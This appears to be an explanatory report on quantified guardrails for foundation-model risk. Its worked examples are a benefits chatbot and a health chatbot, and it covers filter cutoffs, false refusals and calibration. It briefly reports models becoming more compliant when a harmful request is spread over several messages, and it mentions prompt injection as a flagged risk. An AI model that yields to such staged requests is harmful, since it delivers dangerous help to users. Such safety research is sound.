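# Quantified guardrails in the socio-technical risk assessment of foundation models

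## Foundation models, the social harms they contribute to, and how risk is assessed

Foundation models, which European Union law calls general-purpose AI models, are AI models trained on very large and varied data that can be put to many different uses. They include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and public bodies build products on them, and some of those products contribute to social harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe such harms would be, then deciding what to do. One tool for making that decision is a quantified guardrail, which sets a numerical limit on a measured harm and states the consequence for crossing it. Both the measure and the limit depend on a sound account of the harm.

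The risks of older AI systems were easier to describe. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers used to build one model per problem, such as deciding whether to approve a loan or whether an image shows a cancerous cell. The model's use was therefore clear to anyone who knew the model. A foundation model may summarise contracts in one office and write bedtime stories in another. It may also underlie thousands of products, mostly out of sight, and *Mapping the individual, social and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues) argues that this makes its harms hard to trace. The generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) acknowledges that some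 risks are unknown, and others are known but hard to estimate, because the people, uses, inputs and outputs vary so widely.

Socio-technical harm arises from a model together with the people, institutions and setting involved in its use. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2022) describes it as adverse lived experience resulting from the interplay of technical components and power in society. Assessors therefore cannot identify the harm from the model's output alone.

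If someone in England asks a chatbot for help with living costs, it might reply that people on low incomes can apply online for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who earn little or nothing. This reply is useful to a British citizen but may be dangerous for a student from abroad. Most temporary migrants hold visas on the condition of "no recourse to public funds", and the UK government's *Public funds* lists Universal Credit among the benefits they may not claim. *Cross-government guidance for local authorities and councils in England* (2026) warns that receiving a listed benefit may count as a breach of that condition and could affect a person's status or future applications. Glasgow Caledonian University's *No recourse to public funds* tells students that, under many visa categories, a claim may also lead to a bar on returning to the UK for at least 12 months. The same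 reply would be much less dangerous if the chatbot gave it to a council caseworker, who can look up the person's immigration status before anyone applies.

Wrongly telling migrants not to claim also harms them. Refugees can claim Universal Credit if they are otherwise eligible, and workers under the condition keep any right to statutory sick pay they have earned. A chatbot that told every migrant to claim nothing would prevent breaches of the condition but leave some people without money they are owed.

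Checking replies against official guidance catches part of this. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, did so with more than 22,000 synthetic questions about public services. It found the models generally accurate, but with a long tail of badly wrong answers. One model told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant that Scotland does not offer. The models were mostly small or are now out of date. But even a model with a perfect score on such a test might give someone a reply that is correct for most people but wrong for them.

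That person may also be badly placed to notice. *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers* (Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar, 2024), a study of immigrants and refugees in Canada, explains that newcomers do not know the country's rules, often face a language barrier, and are going through a difficult period. It adds that people come to trust a tool that is usually right, so a model that rarely errs may be more hazardous than one that errs often.

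### Three ways of sorting the harms

Shelby and colleagues built their taxonomy from 172 articles and frameworks about all kinds of algorithmic systems, and they classify harms by what happens to people. Representational harms include stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a social group. Allocative harms occur when a system withholds money or opportunities, for instance by wrongly denying people of colour welfare benefits or kidney transplants. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Interpersonal harms include stalking, privacy violations and loss of control over one's own life. Societal harms include damage to public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy and the environment.

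In the Canadian study, Nejadgholi and colleagues found that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, served newcomers unequally. They asked it in 32 languages which vaccines a newcomer's children should get, and counted how many of the 11 vaccines in the Canadian standard each answer named. The English answer named 91 per cent, the Arabic 45 per cent, and the Tamil and Somali none. In another test, they asked what jobs a newcomer with five years' experience could get and varied only the country of origin. The suggested jobs had an average median salary of $46,000 for people from the Philippines, Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Mexico and Venezuela, and $66,000 for people from five richer countries. The job test rested on one list of suggestions per country, and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so neither result describes current models. The same design, which holds the question fixed and varies who is asking, can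 still be used to test them.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues covered only foundation models and related generative AI. They coded 167 papers, most of them academic, into 14 categories of risk and harm and recorded whether each paper implied effects on individuals, on society or on the biosphere, meaning ecosystems and the living things in them. Bias and societal prejudice came up in 42.5 per cent of the papers at the individual level, misinformation in 26.9 per cent and unreliable performance in 25.7 per cent. Environmental effects at the biospheric level came up in 11.4 per cent, and extreme or catastrophic risks in about 1 per cent. These percentages show what researchers had written about by late 2023, not how often a harm occurs or how bad it is.

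NIST's voluntary guidance for organisations lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. Some are named for an outcome, such as environmental impacts or harmful bias. Others are named for a kind of content or a source of trouble, such as "confabulation" (confidently stated falsehood), hateful content, abusive imagery, and relations between people and AI systems that lead to over-reliance.

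The lists overlap heavily but differ in a few of the harms they include. Only Shelby and colleagues include the extra work people do to make a product function for them, as when a speaker changes her accent for a voice assistant, and the harm of being denied the chance to self-identify. Only Domínguez Hernández and colleagues include harm to animals and have categories for breaches of law and for dependence on opaque, proprietary systems. NIST has separate categories for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for untraceable components from outside suppliers. It excludes speculative risks from more advanced future systems, and it mentions effects on the labour market but does not make them one of its twelve categories.

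How an assessor classifies a harm affects what she looks for next. The Universal Credit reply, for example, might not fit any of NIST's headings, because the sentence about low incomes is not false, though a version that got the rules wrong would be confabulation. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues would probably class it as unreliable performance. In Shelby and colleagues' scheme, it is a loss of service or opportunity that falls on one group. An assessor who starts there will ask which users the product fails, and may then think to test it with visa holders.

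*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that institutions choose their risk categories for their own reasons. Companies, for example, build taxonomies partly to serve their operations and to meet regulation. Governments also have their own reasons. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its risk management framework, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) web page. In 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview confirmed that a revision was under way and still listed the generative AI profile. The instruction concerns the general framework, but three of the profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover largely the same topics.

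### The steps of a risk assessment

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. An assessment turns that definition into a sequence of tasks, which the benefits chatbot can illustrate.

The assessor begins by identifying who will use the chatbot, what they will ask it, and who else its answers could affect. For example, a student's children may lose their home in Britain because of its answers, even though they never used it themselves. This step limits all the later ones, because assessors can't estimate the likelihood of a harm they haven't thought of.

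The next step is to estimate likelihood and severity. The figures below are invented to show how the estimate works for one harm, in which a migrant receives Universal Credit in breach of a visa condition because a chatbot's reply left the condition out.

| Quantity | Invented value | Who is best placed to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Universal Credit each month | 100,000 | Deployer |
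| Share that come from people under the condition | 1 in 20 | Deployer, with help from advice services |
| Share of replies to them that omit the condition | 1 in 50 | Developer or deployer, by testing |
| Share of those people who then claim and receive the benefit | 1 in 10 | Affected people and their advisers |

Multiplying down the column gives 100,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 10 people a month. Severity needs a separate estimate. It is high here because some of the ten may lose the right to stay in the country.

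*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, which help show what each number is based on. Capability evaluation examines the model and its technical parts, and would supply the 1 in 50 figure. Human interaction evaluation studies what people do with the output, and the 1 in 10 figure must come from this layer. Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on institutions and society, such as a general loss of trust in official advice. The table has no row for these effects. The Google DeepMind team describes capability testing as the main current approach to safety evaluation, but insufficient by itself.

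The assessor then evaluates the risk by comparing it with the organisation's risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk the organisation has decided to accept. This amount cannot be calculated. For example, a council might tolerate ten wrong bin-collection dates a month but not a single lost visa.

If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it. It could have the chatbot ask about immigration status before discussing benefits, send such questions to a human adviser, or drop the topic. If asking about status cuts the omissions from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, the estimate falls to one person a month, or twelve a year. This is the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are in place. The organisation must compare it with the tolerance again. The safeguard may also create a new risk, for instance that people without lawful status stop asking for help they could get.

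Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use, because users change, developers update models, and governments revise their rules. The British guidance on public funds for councils, for example, dates from August 2026, and its publishers intend to amend it as needed, so a reply that passed a test before an amendment could fail after it.

An assessor could do all of this qualitatively, describing the harm, ranking its likelihood and severity in words such as "unlikely" and "severe", and relying on interviews, expert judgement and open-ended probing. A quantitative assessment uses measured or estimated values, which lets her compare two versions of a product or check whether a safeguard worked. Weidinger and colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory evaluation from directed evaluation, in which the evaluator picks a target, turns it into an observable metric and measures it.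 They note that exploration can raise new questions for directed tests. In the chatbot case, an afternoon with a migrants' advice service would probably reveal the visa problem, and the assessor could then count how often it occurs.

Some of the numbers in the table are weak. A developer can measure the omission rate closely by asking the question thousands of times, but the share of people who act on the reply might be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and the estimate of ten people a month is no more reliable than that guess. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that harmful uses that are fairly easy to understand one at a time may have social effects that are much harder to trace. They add that a moderate harm to the planet, cumulative and difficult to perceive, may affect billions of people, while a significant harm to a few stays limited in scope. They conclude that it is hard to add up benefits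 and harms precisely enough to capture the full range. This is a reason not to combine everything into one total, but a much weaker reason not to count a single, well-described failure such as the omitted condition.

### Assessing the use as well as the model

If the same model were moved from the benefits service to a visitor centre at a tourist attraction, it would omit visa conditions at the same rate, but the estimated risk would drop to almost nothing because hardly anyone there would ask about Universal Credit. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM Research conclude more generally that which risks matter depends on how a model is used. A false summary of a film review for private reading matters little, but a false summary of a legal contract may be serious.

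They propose to identify risks separately for six things. The *use case* is the broad domain, such as hiring, and often the level at which the law applies. The *use* is the specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews. *Context* covers who interacts with the system and where the output goes. The remaining three are the *data* used in training or later adjustment, the *model* itself and the *prompt*, meaning the input and instructions the model receives. One attraction of the scheme is that organisations can reuse findings. Once an organisation has established a model's tendency to produce toxic text, it need only examine the new use and context in its next project.

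To test the idea, the IBM team asked a panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, under what conditions each of five risks should be flagged. The panel named fourteen conditions, which the team turned into separate questionnaires for the people who define the use, the data scientists who choose the model, and those who put it to work. Their worked example is a question-answering agent at a visitor centre. Members of the public will type into it and see its replies, and some may be malicious, so the answers to the questionnaires flag a risk of prompt injection, in which a user manipulates the model by how they word a request. If a model's documentation has no information on whether the training data was screened for toxic content, and no benchmark results exist, the team would also flag a risk of toxic content, though it leaves the decision to the organisation,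 based on its tolerance for risk.

A flag in this scheme marks only a "potential risk", and people still have to judge its relevance, likelihood and consequences. The paper reports no trial of the questionnaires in a working organisation. The scheme also excludes harms not tied to any of the six parts, such as effects on jobs, communities and the environment. An assessor would have to return to the wider taxonomies for those, because they could assess a thousand uses separately and find nothing wrong with any of them, even if the combined effect on employment was large.

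### Who holds which information

The questionnaires come in three parts because no single person knows enough to fill them all in. Knowledge is also divided between organisations. The developer knows what data went into the model and which tests it ran, but often discloses little about either. The deployer, which puts the model into a product, knows the model's purpose and instructions and, if it keeps records, what users ask.

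The British government's chatbot is a current example of this split. According to the page *About GOV.UK Chat*, it runs on the same language model as Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, and answers only from official guidance, with links to the pages it used. Anthropic can know how the model behaves in general, but the government chose the source material and the links, which directly affect whether a visa holder sees the warning.

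Regulators and other public authorities know the rules, and they may see the harm when a case reaches them. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, could learn that a student had received Universal Credit in breach of a visa, but it would have no obvious way to know that a chatbot had suggested claiming it. To connect the breach to the chatbot, a regulator would need the deployer's records and the student's own account.

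Affected people know what they asked a model, what they understood from its answer and how the answer affected them. They and the people who help them also know about uses that developers didn't plan for. Interviews by Nejadgholi and colleagues with service providers in Canada confirmed that newcomers mostly used ChatGPT to fill in forms, which can put insurance card numbers and home addresses into a company's data. The researchers offered no test for that hazard because realistic test conditions are hard to create.

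## What a quantified guardrail is, and what it is not

An assessor who estimates a risk must also decide what result would be bad enough to act on. A quantified guardrail fixes that decision before anyone has seen the results. It combines a metric (a number computed by a stated procedure to represent a property of a model or its use), a test procedure, a threshold, and a stated consequence of crossing it. Its author must first name the harm and the population of uses, meaning the people, questions and settings that the limit covers. The author should also name someone to apply the limit and a date for reviewing it, or the guardrail will soon stop working.

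Suppose a company is building a chatbot to answer health questions from the British public. Some users will describe the symptoms of a stroke or of meningitis without recognising them, and a reply that recommends rest and painkillers could kill them. The company might adopt this fictional guardrail:

| Part | The health chatbot's version |
|---|---|
| Harm | Someone who needs urgent care delays getting it because of a reply |
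| Population of uses | Questions in English from adults in Britain who describe symptoms that need urgent care |
| Metric | Share of these questions that end in an unsafe reply, meaning one that does not tell the user to get urgent care |
| Test procedure | Emergency nurses write 10,000 questions, the finished product answers each one once, and two doctors judge every reply by a written rule, with a third to settle disagreements |
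| Threshold | 1 in 500, so the product passes with 20 unsafe replies and fails with 21 |
| Consequence | The company does not release the chatbot or, if it is already in use, switches off answers about symptoms within a day |
| Responsible person | The medical director, who can stop a release and does not report to the product's manager |
| Review date | Every six months, and before any change to the model, its instructions or its filters |

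### What fails when a part is missing

Without a named harm, the testers will probably count whatever is easiest to count, such as factual errors. A reply that gives the wrong incubation period for chickenpox would then count as much as one that tells someone having a stroke to go to bed. Naming the harm gives people something to check the metric against, though it does not guarantee that the metric is a valid measure of that harm.

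If the company doesn't state the population, the same chatbot can pass or fail depending on which questions the tester picks. If it gives an unsafe reply to 1 in 100 people with urgent symptoms, it fails the test above, with about 100 unsafe replies to 10,000 questions. If the tester adds 90,000 questions about colds and sunburn, the same 100 unsafe replies come to 1 in 1,000, and the chatbot passes. Stating the population also makes clear whom the limit doesn't cover, such as teenagers and anyone who writes in Polish in this example.

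Without a metric, the company has only a principle, such as "the chatbot must handle emergencies safely", and no test result would violate it. With a metric but no fixed procedure, two honest testers may report different rates. One may test the bare model while the other tests the finished product, or one may ask each question once while the other asks it five times and counts the best reply. Even with a fixed procedure, the count will vary slightly by chance from one test to the next.

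Without a threshold, people argue about what is acceptable after the result comes in, when they have already announced a launch date. Without a consequence, the company can fail its own test, publish the figure and release the chatbot anyway. If nobody in particular has to carry out the consequence, it may never happen. For example, the engineers may expect the doctors to object while the doctors think of themselves as advisers, so the launch goes ahead.

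A guardrail needs a review date because its limit can stop working as intended even if nobody changes it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that use a language model's internal state to detect harmful prompts. They set each classifier to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the classifier. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The share at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. A common check, which measures whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, would have missed the problem because its result barely changed. The company should therefore review its guardrail whenever it changes the model, as well as every six months.

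A useless product could still pass a guardrail that has all eight parts. If the chatbot refused every question and gave out the emergency number instead, it would never produce an unsafe reply. The company therefore needs a second guardrail against false refusals, or refusals to answer harmless requests. For example, it might allow the chatbot to refuse no more than 2 in 100 ordinary health questions.

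### Scores, triggers and bans

Many published numbers about AI harm have a metric and even a threshold but no consequence. IBM's *Harm Metric*, part of its AI governance software, uses another model to score text for harmful content. Its default threshold is 0.7, and IBM's example shows how to change it to 0.5. The customer decides what happens when a text crosses the threshold. IBM also labels the threshold a "lower limit" without explaining whether scores above or below it count as failures, which is not obvious for a score that measures harm.

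*GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025), also from IBM, comes closer to a guardrail with a system that monitors a model in use. One of its monitors scores how relevant users' prompts are to the product's purpose, keeps a rolling average and compares it with a threshold that the customer sets. When a monitor detects a problem, the system sends a notice, which is a weak consequence because it commits nobody to act. Prompts that stray from the product's purpose are also only a rough sign of harm.

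Some AI companies' policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger added safeguards. A model can cross one without having harmed anyone.

The European Union's AI Act uses a number that is even less directly related to harm. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, though it can argue that its model is an exception. A common approximation for training a language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13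 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With twice as much text, it would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold.

Neither figure depends on what the model writes. The developer could train the larger model further on medical emergencies and cut its unsafe replies from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and its compute would hardly change or rise slightly. A compute trigger is attractive because a developer can calculate the number before the model exists. The EU uses it to decide which developers must assess their risks closely, but it doesn't determine whether the risks they find are acceptable.

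An absolute prohibition, by contrast, has no acceptable rate of violation. If the law forbids the company to sell users' health records, selling one record in 10,000 is a breach. Even a guardrail with a threshold of zero differs from a prohibition, because the company passes it whenever the test finds no violations. If the next reply after the test contains a violation, the company has still passed the guardrail, though it would have breached a prohibition.

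### Run-time filters

Engineers often use the word "guardrail" for a run-time filter, which is software that scores single prompts or replies during use and blocks those above a cutoff. The filter's cutoff determines what happens to one message, whereas the threshold in a quantified guardrail determines what happens to the whole product. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, set out the usual design. The filter gives each reply *y* a risk score *S(y)* and compares it with a cutoff *τ*:

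show *y* if *S(y)* ≤ *τ*; block *y* if *S(y)* > *τ*

The filter can make two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the probability that it shows a reply, given that the reply is harmful:

P(shown | harmful)

Its false refusal rate is the probability that it blocks a reply, given that the reply is harmless:

P(blocked | harmless)

Kuamr and colleagues call the miss rate "residual risk", but residual risk usually also depends on how often the model writes something harmful, how many people act on it and how severe the resulting harm is. A filter that misses half of all harmful replies may leave very little risk if the model rarely produces one.

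Suppose the health chatbot, without a filter, gives unsafe replies to 100 of the 10,000 urgent test questions. The company adds a filter that reads each question and reply together. If the score is above the cutoff, the user sees a refusal and the telephone numbers for urgent care. The company also runs 10,000 ordinary questions, to which all the replies are harmless, and counts the refusals. The results might look like this:

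| Cutoff | Unsafe replies missed, out of 100 | Urgent questions that end in an unsafe reply | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 1% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.05% | 10% |

For any one filter, this trade-off follows logically. Every reply that scores above 0.5 also scores above 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.2 blocks everything that a cutoff of 0.5 does, and usually more. Lowering the cutoff therefore can't increase the misses or reduce the false refusals.

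Lowering the cutoff stops more unsafe replies but also refuses more ordinary questions, and the ratio between the two depends on how common the harm is. If the chatbot receives a million questions a month and 1 in 100 is urgent, a cutoff of 0.5 stops 80 unsafe replies and refuses 9,900 ordinary questions, or about 124 for each unsafe reply stopped. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 stops 15 more unsafe replies and refuses another 89,100 ordinary questions, or 5,940 for each additional unsafe reply stopped.

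Some standard ways of choosing a cutoff ignore this. The Youden index, one of two methods in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), adds the share of harmful items that the filter catches to the share of harmless items that it lets through, and picks the cutoff with the highest total. For the health chatbot, the totals are 1.598 at a cutoff of 0.8, 1.79 at 0.5 and 1.85 at 0.2, so the company would choose 0.2 and turn away a tenth of its ordinary users. The other method sets the cutoff by the lowest score among the known harmful items, which is meant to catch every one of them, however many false refusals result.

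Real filters show the same pattern, though less smoothly. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports on a filter for malicious speech that, at a cutoff of 0.10, missed 1.55 per cent of malicious recordings and wrongly flagged 0.45 per cent of harmless ones. At 0.70 the filter missed 5.56 per cent and flagged no harmless recordings. Neither rate changed between 0.20 and 0.35. The trade-off may also be worse for some harms than for others. In tests of the text and image filter in *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), most types of unsafe request remained fairly easy to separate from harmless ones across a range of cutoffs, but one type did not, and an average miss rate would hide that difference.

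False refusals often come from words that signal danger in other settings. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" In a health service the mistake can be more serious. Microsoft sells a filter that grades the severity of text as safe, low, medium or high, and customers choose the grade at which flagging starts. Its examples of low-severity self-harm content include a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A health chatbot with the cutoff at "low" would flag that message. Microsoft calls this setting the "least restrictive", although it flags more than the medium or high setting, so a customer who relied on the label could choose the opposite of what they wanted.

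Kumar and colleagues make a broader claim, the "No Free Lunch" hypothesis, that any attempt to minimise missed harms will necessarily make replies less useful, increase false refusals or slow the product down. They did not prove it, but tested 22 filters and filter settings on five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, Microsoft's filter scored 1.000 on a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but 0.010 on one set of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on most attacks when told to reason step by step, but took about eight seconds per prompt.

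Their results are weaker evidence for a trade-off between missed harms and false refusals when a company can switch filters. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a simple prompt, matched or beat OpenAI's moderation service on all ten sets and took at most about a third of a second longer. A company that can't meet both of its limits at any cutoff therefore has good reason to try another filter. All the systems tested are now old, and the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of those systems.

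Two filters with similar accuracy may make opposite mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 per cent of the harmless items and missed 8 per cent of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 per cent and missed 54 per cent. Both models are small and dated, but the newer GPT-5.4-mini still missed 19 per cent of the harmful items.

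### What a score of 0.6 means

A filter's score often looks like a probability. The score is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the replies that score about 0.8 are harmful. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort replies into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of replies that are harmful, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If 200 replies score about 0.8 and 120 of them are harmful, the gap in that bin is about 0.2.

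Poor calibration does no harm if the company chooses its cutoff by measuring both kinds of error, as in the example above. Rescaling the scores without changing their order would change the cutoff's number but not what the filter blocks. Poor calibration becomes a problem when someone chooses a cutoff based on what it seems to mean, such as "more likely than not" to be harmful, or copies a cutoff from one filter to another.

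Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, measured how many decisions calibration can change. They scored pictures from three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by how closely each matched a given concept, such as unsafe content or an identifiable person. They treated the raw score as a probability, calibrated it against human labels, and compared the decisions from the raw and calibrated scores at cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.95. In the most affected of six settings, calibration changed 16.9 per cent of decisions at a cutoff of 0.60. In each of the other five, the largest change was between 9.7 and 15.1 per cent, at a cutoff between 0.45 and 0.55. Calibration changes a decision only if the raw and calibrated scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, so a small correction matters most where many scores lie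 close to the cutoff.

These percentages count disagreements, and Xu and colleagues had no independent record of which decisions were right. Calibration did make the scores fit the human labels better, reducing the calibration error from 0.176 to 0.081 in the most affected setting, though each setting had only 192 labelled examples. The raw score was not designed as a probability, so a purpose-built filter may do better. Still, a company that writes "we block everything above 0.6" into its test procedure should also record the filter version and the calibration method.

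A filter can be good at telling harmful from harmless content and still be badly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable probabilities than a lesser-known rival. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in his main comparison were overconfident. He reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with one correction per model, without changing any decisions. Other filters produce almost no intermediate scores. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a filter that reasons in words before it judges scored 99.8 per cent of items at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust its cutoff. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

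### How a filter can bring a product under its limit

Without a filter, the health chatbot exceeds its limit of 1 unsafe reply in 500. With the filter's cutoff at 0.5, it gives 20 unsafe replies to 10,000 questions, which just meets that limit, and refuses 1 per cent of ordinary questions, within the limit of 2 per cent. At 0.8 it gives too many unsafe replies, and at 0.2 it refuses too many people. If the company tightened the limit on unsafe replies to 1 in 1,000, none of the three cutoffs would meet both limits. The company would then have to improve the model, find a better filter or keep the chatbot off the market.

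In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, used measurements to work through this kind of decision. They sent 1,250 prompts written by trained annotators to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 and had people label the replies. They then compared three places to put the same filter.

| What the filter checks | Turns that end in a harmful reply | Turns that end in a useful, harmless reply |
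|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.68% | 94.0% |
| Replies only | 2.40% | 85.68% |
| Prompts only | 1.28% | 47.84% |
| Both | 0.96% | 45.84% |

Their rule is to set a ceiling on the share of harmful replies and then choose the most useful arrangement that stays under it. Lowering the ceiling from 2.4 to 2.3 per cent would force a company to switch from filtering only replies to filtering prompts instead, which would cut the share of useful replies from 86 to 48 per cent. No arrangement met a ceiling below 0.96 per cent. These results show how much can depend on a small change in the ceiling, although the rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the team deliberately included a lot of harmful material.

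The filter did not flag 30 of the 46 harmful replies. Hu and colleagues also tried rewriting flagged replies instead of blocking them, which raised the useful share to 95.04 per cent, but the same 30 harmful replies still reached users. Some rewritten replies on subjects close to self-harm also left out information about crisis support, an omission that a health company would not notice if it relied on these two percentages alone.

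*Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built by IBM researchers that suggests risks, tests and suitable models based on a developer's description of the intended use. The paper's example is a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. The tool can repeat a risk test with a filter added, so the developer sees how much the filter helps. The customer's own policy supplies the criteria for accepting a model, so the tool can use a threshold, but the customer must choose it.

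The tool is less suitable for a hard limit because of how it combines test scores. It converts each score to 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the model is above average, average or below average among a group of reference models, and then takes a weighted average. With equal weights, a model that is above average on privacy and below average on toxic language gets 0, the same as a model that is average on both. A model can also be above average in a group of poor models. The health company needs the original count to know whether its chatbot misses more than 1 emergency in 500.

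### Harm that builds up over a conversation

The examples so far treat each reply as harmful or harmless by itself. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that in education, therapy and care, harm often emerges gradually from replies that each look acceptable. They borrow a description from robotics, in which a conversation moves from one state to the next:

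sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

Here sₜ is everything relevant that has happened by turn t, aₜ is the model's reply, and ξₜ is what the model does not control, such as the user's mood. An ordinary filter checks aₜ, while Ramnauth and colleagues ask whether the reply will keep the conversation within a set of acceptable states. In their example, someone tells a mental health chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared. A sympathetic reply that suggests getting some rest might pass a check on its tone and content and still be dangerous in that conversation.

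The researchers propose an "observer", a second system that checks each reply against rules about the conversation so far before the user sees it. One rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50 when the user seems very frustrated. A reply that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.05 but fails with a tolerance of 0.01. The observer therefore has cutoffs like any other filter, with the same trade-off between misses and false refusals. It takes in more of the conversation, but it has to estimate things like frustration from text. The researchers do not claim an absolute guarantee.

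The health chatbot could easily fail in this gradual way. A user mentions a headache, and the chatbot suggests fluids and rest. Several messages later she says that her neck is stiff, and it suggests a warm compress. Then she says that light hurts her eyes and asks how to darken her bedroom. Each reply suits its own question, but the three symptoms together can mean meningitis, and a test made up of single questions would not reveal the problem. Single-message tests of deliberate misuse have a similar weakness. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), models that seemed robust when a simulated user made a harmful request in one message became much more compliant when the user spread it over several.

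The definition of a quantified guardrail still works if the company counts conversations instead of replies. The metric becomes the share of conversations in which a user reveals urgent symptoms and never hears that she needs urgent care. The nurses would have to write patients who reveal their symptoms gradually, and the doctors would have to read whole transcripts, so the company could probably afford far fewer tests. It would also need a new threshold. If each reply had an independent 1 in 500 chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a 20-reply conversation would be 1 − 0.998^20, or about 3.9 per cent. This calculation leaves out the meningitis case, in which no single reply breaks the rule.

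Some harms develop too slowly to appear in a test conversation. A user might come to rely on the chatbot over a year and stop seeing her doctor, and the company could not observe that before release. It could survey regular users, set a limit on the share who have put off an appointment because of the chatbot, and promise to withdraw the symptom feature if the share exceeds that limit. That would be a complete quantified guardrail, but it could only take effect after some of those users had missed care they needed.

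## Turning a social harm into a metric

The health chatbot's metric is fairly easy to write, because doctors mostly agree about which symptoms need urgent care. People disagree far more about what is hateful, unfair or misleading. To measure such a harm, someone has to define it, choose observable signs of it, write a test, score the replies and combine the scores. Each decision affects the result, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 means little until all of them are documented.

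Social scientists have long faced this problem with concepts such as intelligence and social class, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied their methods to computer systems. They begin with height, which seems to need no theory. But someone must still decide whether shoes count and what to do about a person who uses a wheelchair, and the ruler may slip. They write the *n*th measurement of a person's height as

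ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where *h* is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors are random and centre on zero, the average of many measurements approaches *h*. Heights on dating websites behave differently. Men exaggerate more often than women, and by more, so even a million profiles would give the wrong average and the wrong gap between the sexes.

Random errors make a metric less reliable, meaning that it gives different results when nothing has changed. Systematic errors make it less valid, meaning that it measures something other than the intended harm. Repeating a test reduces random error but not systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the distinction between reliability and validity to AI models that judge text.

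A reliable metric can do serious damage if it measures the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that American healthcare organisations use to choose patients for extra help. It treats the future cost of a patient's care as a sign of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and only 18 per cent of the patients that one such model selected were Black. An unreliable metric is easier to spot. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a jump too large to be explained by a change in his teaching.

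Sometimes the definition is sound but the arithmetic is wrong. Universal Credit, the benefit in the earlier chatbot example, depends on monthly income. The system added up wages received in a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose money they needed.

### From a concept to a score

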